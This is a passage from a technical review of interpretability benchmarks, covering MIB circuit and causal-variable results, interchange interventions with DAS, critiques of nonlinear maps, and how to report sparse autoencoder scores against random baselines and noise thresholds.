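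| Patching edges one at a time, counterfactual activations | not reported | not reported | not reported | 2.30 |
| Shared task: hybrid ensemble | not reported | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2.43 |
| Shared task: stable edges | not reported | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.89 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, which is much faster than patching the edges one at a time. Integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between the two inputs. The hybrid ensemble averages the edge scores of four methods. The stable-edges method recomputes the scores on resampled training data, drops edges whose effect changes sign, and solves an optimisation problem to assemble the circuit.

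On CMD, the good methods score far better than random and close to one another. The improvement from 0.03 to 0.02 on IOI is tiny compared with the gap from the random score of 0.75, and the results have no error bars. The new methods were not reliably better. On multiple-choice questions with Llama, stable edges had a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching. A third team's method, which scores whole paths through the network, reached 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen.

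A method would get a CMD of 0.75 and a CPR of 0.25 if its circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at all nine sizes and the curve then rose in a straight line to 1 for the full model. The random CMD scores of 0.68 to 0.75 fit this pattern. The CPR results include no random baseline, but this calculation suggests one of about 0.25. A version of attribution patching that scores whole components has a CPR of 0.26 to 0.30 on seven of eleven combinations of task and model, which may be little better than random.

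The hybrid ensemble had the highest CPR score for IOI in GPT-2, at 2.43, which means that, averaged over the sizes, its circuits scored more than twice as high as the full model. One of MIB's own baselines, patching edges one at a time, had already reached 2.30. A circuit can outscore the full model by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as negative name movers. Leaving them out is useful for finding the components that help, but it makes the circuit a less accurate picture of GPT-2.

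The ranking is different on the model with a known circuit, where methods are scored by their AUROC for telling the circuit's edges from the rest. Attribution patching scored 0.78 there with average activations and 0.73 with counterfactual ones, whereas on CMD, average activations did worse on all eleven combinations. This may be an example of the problem Miller and colleagues identified, because MIB calculates CMD with counterfactual ablations, which favours methods that use the same kind. One artificial model is too little evidence to reject CMD. But the new methods have no published scores on that model, so their better faithfulness is not yet evidence that they find the right edges more often.

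### Locating a variable

MIB's other track starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm. Someone adding 13 and 25 first adds the ones digits and checks whether to carry a 1. If the model does something similar, then some part of its activations should hold a variable for the carry. Researchers test this with an interchange intervention:

1. Choose a base input, such as 13 + 25, and a counterfactual, such as 17 + 28. The base has no carry and the counterfactual does.
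2. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base input with the counterfactual's carry. The ones digit is still 8, but the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 1, so the answer is 48.
3. Run the model on both inputs, transfer the part of the activations that supposedly holds the carry from the counterfactual to the base, and check whether the model answers 48.

An answer of 38 would mean the intervention had no effect, and an answer of 45 would mean it transferred the whole problem. The score is the share of examples on which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

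To isolate the part that holds the variable, a method uses a featurizer, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation, and it is supervised, since it trains on examples of the intended changes. If it finds that a single direction $u$ of length 1 holds the variable, the intervention is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big((h_{\text{counterfactual}} - h_{\text{base}}) \cdot u\big)\,u$$

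which changes the activation along $u$ and nowhere else. The naive baseline has no featurizer and transfers the full vector. The other baselines learn which neurons, principal components or SAE latents to transfer. (MIB uses "neuron" for any single position in the list of activations.) Besides the four tasks, this track includes RAVEL's questions about cities.

These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B, as percentages averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

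| Method | City's continent | City's country | Carry | Answer's letter | Answer's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) | 77 (100) | 46 (68) |
| Selected neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) | 86 (100) | 66 (73) |
| Selected SAE latents | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) | 80 (99) | 58 (65) |
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) | 94 (100) | 77 (91) |
| Shared task: orthogonal | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 53 (65) | not tested | not tested |
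| Shared task: nonlinear | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | not tested | 95 (100) | 81 (94) |

Among MIB's own methods, DAS did best on nearly every variable, while SAE latents did no better than neurons. Mueller and colleagues note one exception, the continent variable in Gemma-2, where the SAE leads by one point at the best layer (72 to 71) in the shared task's results. They also found that SAEs sometimes came close to the best method and sometimes close to the worst.

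As in AxBench, part of DAS's advantage comes from supervision, because it can learn whatever direction the task needs, while an SAE offers a fixed set of latents. The comparison between SAE latents and neurons is fair, because neurons are also a fixed set and both methods learn from the same examples which ones to use. If SAE latents were the units in which the model computes, choosing among them should have worked better than choosing among neurons.

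A high score can mislead unless it is compared with the full-vector baseline. At Llama's best layer, DAS transferred the answer's letter with 100% success, but so did the baseline, which transfers the entire vector. The vector at that layer presumably holds little else that affects the answer, so DAS's perfect score there doesn't show that it can isolate the letter. The average over layers is more informative because it includes layers where the vector mixes the letter with other things. On that average, DAS scored 94 and the full vector scored 77. For the answer's position, the SAE scored 65 at the best layer, below the full vector's 68.

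Some of these differences may be noise. The multiple-choice task has only 110 training questions and 50 private test questions. With 50 independent questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

Only one team entered this track of the shared task, with two extensions of DAS. One adds a small neural network and nonlinear functions during training, and the other adds only one nonlinear function. Both improved on DAS by 8 to 12 points on RAVEL's three variables in Llama. The orthogonal version made no difference for the carry variable.

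### Several circuits, any algorithm

More than one circuit in a network can pass all these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started from candidate algorithms and tested them with interchange interventions, several algorithms fitted the same network, and a single algorithm fitted different parts of it.

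These networks are tiny, and large ones trained on many tasks at once may allow fewer alternatives. But researchers have already found alternatives in GPT-2 small. The simpler IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues tested was at least as faithful as the full one, and the greater-than circuit remained as faithful with half its edges removed. MIB's scores don't show whether a circuit has alternatives, because two methods can both have a CMD of 0.02 and choose different edges.

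One response is to require more than faithfulness. Requiring completeness rules out some alternatives, namely circuits that contain only one of two redundant parts. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria. Adding criteria leaves fewer candidate circuits but doesn't guarantee that only one remains, and the IOI circuit shows how hard the stricter criteria are to meet.

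A researcher may also not need a unique circuit. Someone who wants to know whether a model detects repeated names can accept any of several circuits, as long as all of them include duplicate detection. The researcher then has to look for other circuits before making a claim, and has to limit the claim to what the circuits share.

A more serious problem with interchange interventions is that the test's definition allows nonlinear maps, although DAS uses a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Sufficiently flexible maps can fit even models with random weights.

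Roughly, such a map can identify which input produced an activation, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and output the result as one of its coordinates. When the experimenter changes that coordinate, the map converts the change into an activation that makes the network produce the required answer. The test then succeeds even though the network never computed the variable. Hewitt and Liang had shown that a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. Interventions were supposed to be stronger evidence than probes, but they have the same flaw when the map is powerful enough.

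Researchers usually guard against this by allowing only linear maps, on the assumption that networks store features as directions. Sutter and colleagues accept that some such assumption is necessary, arguing that without it researchers have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. A successful test with DAS therefore supports the conditional claim that, if the model stores the variable linearly, this is where it does so.

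Arad, Belinkov and colleagues raise this objection against the nonlinear method in their own shared task, and ask for further checks that it finds variables the model actually uses. However, the method uses the extra neural network only in training. The much less flexible orthogonal version also did about as well, so the gains on RAVEL probably don't depend on the additional flexibility.

MIB's private test set gives partial protection against a featurizer that scores well on a variable the network never learned, since a featurizer that has memorised particular names or cities should fail on new ones. The full-vector baseline gives less protection, because it tests whether the featurizer isolates a variable, not whether the network learned it. MIB lacks a randomised-network control, which would fit the same featurizer to randomised copies of the model.

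## Reporting results against baselines

A researcher can run every control described so far and still mislead readers by publishing the score without the control results. An abstract has room for only a few numbers, and later papers often repeat those numbers without stating the conditions under which they were obtained.

### Overstated and narrow claims

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) released SAEs for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Their abstract describes two kinds of evidence: metrics of reconstruction and recovery, and a case study in which selected latents steered the models towards refusing requests. Neither can establish the title's claim that millions of latents are interpretable. Good reconstruction is necessary for a good SAE but not sufficient, as Karvonen and colleagues had written of the same kind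 of metric. The steering result is better evidence, but only about the selected latents. The abstract ends with a more modest claim, that the release is a practical resource for further study.

Critics of a benchmark can overstate what its authors claimed. Korznikov and colleagues write that strong scores in SAEBench had been "taken as evidence that SAEs learn true model features". Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced SAEBench, made a weaker claim. They used the scores to compare designs, and warned that the metrics based on labelled concepts test only a fraction of an SAE's latents and that automated scores may miss what researchers notice when they study latents by hand. The experiments with partly random SAEs therefore refute an interpretation of the scores that Karvonen and colleagues had not defended, although other users might well adopt it.

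Negative results can become overstated in the same way. Korznikov and colleagues say in their introduction that their baselines "match" trained SAEs on reconstruction, with an explained variance of 0.79 against 0.85. The baselines therefore have about 40% more squared error, and the abstract doesn't list reconstruction among the matches. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites them for the finding that random baselines match trained SAEs on explanations, probing and causal editing, without adding that no single baseline does all three. It also cites Paulo and Belrose for the finding that only about 30% of features recur between training runs. That was their figure for Llama, and their two SAEs on Pythia shared 42%.

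Chen gives an example of a claim that stayed narrow. He compared Jev, the commercial model from his earlier tests, with GPT-4 at simulating 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Jev's mean correlation was 0.197 and GPT-4's was 0.160, and Jev did better on 256 of the neurons ($p = 2.3 \times 10^{-8}$). He could have reported simply that Jev beats GPT-4. Instead he added several qualifications:

- Jev had no lead in rank correlation (0.074 against 0.083).
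- About 0.027 of the 0.037 lead came from recognising which texts were active, not from locating the right tokens.
- OpenAI published the data in 2023, so Jev's developers may have trained it on them.

### Protocols for comparison

Each of the four groups offers advice on reporting, and each protocol catches a different error:

| Protocol | What the score is compared with | Extra cost | What it misses |
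|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench guide | Existing designs at several values of L0 | Training and scoring a whole series of SAEs | A metric on which random SAEs do equally well |
| Korznikov and colleagues' checklist | Three partly random SAEs | Three more training runs | Simpler methods that do the job without an SAE |
| Chen's pairing | The best rule that ignores the explanation, and shuffled explanations | One more scoring run | Accurate explanations of trivial latents |
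| Chanin's repeated scoring | The benchmark's own noise | One more evaluation per seed | Luck in training, and metrics that measure the wrong thing |

Testing several values of L0 makes it less likely that an improvement is statistical noise, but it can't rule noise out, although Karvonen and colleagues say it does. If two designs are equally good and the errors are independent, a given one has a 1 in 64 chance of winning at all six values tested. The errors may not be independent, because a benchmark that reuses the same test items can favour the same design each time. Testing several values also takes a lot of computing time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU for each SAE, so two designs at six values of L0 would take about 144 GPU-hours at that rate. Scoring adds more, though Karvonen and colleagues designed their suite to take no more than one to two hours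 per SAE.

The checklist from Korznikov and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train the three frozen variants alongside the new SAE, with the same data and settings.
2. Score all four on every metric used to argue that the SAE's features are meaningful.
3. Repeat with several seeds where feasible.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately, without combining them into one verdict.

This takes about 48 GPU-hours for one seed and 144 for three. The checklist does not specify how large a gap should be.

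Drawing a frozen decoder's random directions from a distribution fitted to real activations can produce a broken baseline. When Korznikov and colleagues did this for a JumpReLU SAE on Llama-3-8B, the baseline had an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, which is chance. It had evidently failed to train. The fully trained SAE scored 0.798 on probing, a lead of 0.30. With directions drawn uniformly, the frozen-decoder baseline scored 0.685, which reduces the lead to 0.11. Researchers should check that a baseline works before reporting a lead over it.

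Chen's pairing takes much less compute. The simple rules need no language model, and the shuffled explanations need only one more run of the scorer. But it tests the explanation rather than the network, so a random network's single-token latents could pass.

Scoring each of two SAEs three times also takes only 6 to 12 hours at the suite's intended speed, with no new training. But repeated scoring cannot correct for luck in training. Among Chanin's four Matryoshka variants, a different one won on sparse probing at $k=1$ with each training seed, so rescoring the four SAEs from one seed would only have made that seed's winner look more certain.

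A researcher with little computing power could start with Chanin's two damaged SAEs. Shuffling a decoder requires no training, and his random SAE needed only a firing threshold tuned on 20,000 tokens. Evaluating each one once then gives a null baseline under the same benchmark settings.

Scores should be compared under the same settings, because settings can change a score as much as training does. Chanin scored one Gemma Scope SAE at 0.820 on automated interpretability with 1,000 sampled latents, and at 0.790 with 200 in a reduced version of the suite. That difference is as large as the one between the trained and constrained SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' abstract. On SCR, the same SAE fell from 0.287 to 0.208. A baseline score can reasonably be copied from another paper only if the settings match. When Chanin used the standard settings, he came within 0.012 of the published scores on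 eight of nine measures.

### A worked example

An absolute report of an SAE might read like this:

> The SAE scores 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.72 on RAVEL. It has therefore learned interpretable features that the model uses.

The wording is invented, but the scores belong to the BatchTopK SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B. The next table adds their best baseline for each metric and Chanin's minimum reliable differences:

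| Metric | Trained SAE | Best baseline | Difference | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 (soft-frozen decoder) | +0.03 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.72 | 0.69 (frozen decoder) | +0.03 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 (soft-frozen decoder) | −0.01 | 0.004 |

The trained SAE beat the baseline by the same margin on automated interpretability and sparse probing, but the margin exceeds the noise only on automated interpretability. On RAVEL, the baseline beat the SAE by more than the minimum reliable difference.

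These verdicts are fragile because the noise figures come from a different SAE, the Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. Chanin also measured the noise on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents from the same layer. With that noise, his formula gives minimum reliable differences of about 0.012, 0.016 and 0.012. Two of the three verdicts then change, because the lead on sparse probing counts as reliable and the deficit on RAVEL does not. The noise can also differ between SAEs by more than Chanin's factor of two. For sparse probing at $k=1$, his tables give a standard deviation of 0.003 on one SAE and 0.009 on another.

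The lead on automated interpretability is also less secure than it looks. The threshold of 0.016 assumes 1,000 latents, but Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 and ran the test once. With 200 latents, Chanin measured a standard deviation of 0.010, and even if that figure were exact, the threshold would be about 0.028. Korznikov and colleagues also give the baseline's score as 0.88 in their main text, which would reduce the lead to 0.02. However, they tested each latent on 100 texts, while SAEBench uses 14. This should reduce the noise, but nobody has measured the noise of their exact test.

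None of these thresholds allows for differences between training runs. For sparse probing and RAVEL, Korznikov and colleagues report standard deviations over three seeds, which give an approximate 95% interval for the true difference:

$$(\bar{x}_{\text{SAE}} - \bar{x}_{\text{base}}) \pm t\,\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{SAE}}^2 + s_{\text{base}}^2}{3}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a mean score, $s$ is the standard deviation of scores between seeds, and $t$ is about 3.1 for sparse probing and 2.8 for RAVEL. For RAVEL, the standard deviations are 0.049 and 0.038, dozens of times the 0.001 that Chanin found when he rescored one SAE. The baseline's lead is tiny compared with this variation between seeds, although it looked reliable against a threshold of 0.004.

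A comparative report could then read:

The SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, against 0.87 for a soft-frozen SAE (one run, 200 latents, noise not measured). It scored 0.72 on sparse probing, against 0.69 for a frozen-decoder SAE (three seeds, 95% interval for the difference −0.02 to 0.08), and 0.72 on RAVEL, against 0.73 for a soft-frozen SAE (95% interval for the difference −0.11 to 0.09). Training the directions freely improved reconstruction, with explained variance of 0.85 against 0.79 for the soft-frozen SAE, a gap far larger than the variation between seeds. The other three results neither establish an improvement nor rule out a substantial one.

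A difference that isn't significant is often mistaken for equality. Karvonen and colleagues caution that a small rise in a score during training can accompany a large improvement in quality, so a gap of 0.03 may be more important than it looks.

The report uses a different baseline for sparse probing than for the other metrics. The lead on probing would be 0.06 against the soft-frozen SAE. A table with all the baselines would avoid having to choose one for each metric. Korznikov and colleagues gave all the variants the same initialisation and data order, so comparing runs with matching seeds might also narrow the intervals, but readers would need the score from each run.

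Publishing the raw test results lets others check the calculation. OpenAI released GPT-4's prediction for every token, and Chen reproduced the published score for all 400 neurons almost exactly. When he recomputed Neuronpedia's fuzzing scores from the stored answers, his score differed from the one on the website for 112 of 1,001 runs.

### The dispute over fixed pass marks

Neither SAEBench nor the checklist from Korznikov and colleagues sets a pass mark, but someone deciding whether to release an SAE or rely on a probe needs a yes or a no. Choosing a mark in advance also makes it harder to redefine success once the results are in. Chen used one to check his test data. Before building new text windows, he required that rules based only on position have an average correlation of at most 0.05 with the true activations. He threw away one set of windows before scoring anything because the strongest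 activations were unevenly placed. In the next set, the rule that always predicts the centre scored 0.003.

One argument against fixed pass thresholds is that scores can saturate, as they did on sparse probing in Chanin's artificial test. A threshold can also be too low to exclude a random artifact. Chanin's random SAE would pass a threshold of 0.70 on sae-probes.

Fixed thresholds also encourage researchers to tune to the test. Suppose a design averages 0.72 on sparse probing, with a standard deviation of 0.026 between seeds, as in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. The best of five runs should score about 0.75 by luck. A researcher who reports only that run could pass a threshold of 0.74 without improving the design. Chen similarly warns that researchers could use the shortcuts he found to inflate explanation scores.

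A pass threshold is also only informative if the control it relies on is sound. Chen decided in advance that his small trained scorer would count as relying on shortcuts if it kept at least half its score when given a blank explanation. It kept 12%, so it passed. But the scorer had never seen a blank explanation in training and may have handled it badly. The version trained without explanations reached 83% of the original score, which showed that most of the score was possible without explanations, a problem the preset test had missed.

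The best compromise is to set a threshold for the margin over a named baseline on each metric. For example, a researcher might require the whole 95% interval for the lead on sparse probing to lie above 0.02. This keeps the commitment but doesn't reward a high score that a random SAE could also reach. A claim that two SAEs match needs a margin as well. A claim that they match within 0.02 on RAVEL would require the whole interval for their difference to lie between −0.02 and 0.02, and the interval in the worked example is about five times as wide as that range.

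### Choosing the baseline in advance

A margin means little if the researcher can choose the baseline after seeing the results. On Chen's new windows, his preset centre rule scored 0.003, and the best fixed position, chosen afterwards from 64, scored 0.015. When he used the true activations to choose the best position for each latent separately, the score rose to 0.171. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.194 with the right explanations, far above both fixed positions. But it beat the separately chosen positions on only 25 of 49 latents, so a researcher could report either a clear success or a tie, depending on the baseline.

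The separately chosen positions are closer to an oracle than to a competing method, because they are chosen using the answers. A scorer that beats them has passed a demanding test, but one that only ties with them may still be using the explanation. Deciding beforehand whether a baseline is an oracle or a competing method prevents this kind of dispute.

Researchers have a reason to choose a weak baseline if they want an SAE to look good and a strong one if they are criticizing it. Korznikov and colleagues report the best of several baselines on each metric. If five baselines were equally good and each average had an independent standard error of 0.01, the highest would exceed its true value by about 0.012 on average. An SAE that beats the best of five has therefore passed a slightly harder test than beating the baselines' true score. If it loses narrowly, the critic should repeat the comparison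 with that baseline on new seeds.

Fixing the list of baselines completely would be a mistake, because researchers may discover other shortcuts later. Chen reported his rule based on the order of OpenAI's texts, but labelled it as one he had found afterwards. Researchers can handle any late discovery the same way, by keeping the original comparison in the report, adding the new baseline beside it, and testing both on data that wasn't used to find the new baseline.
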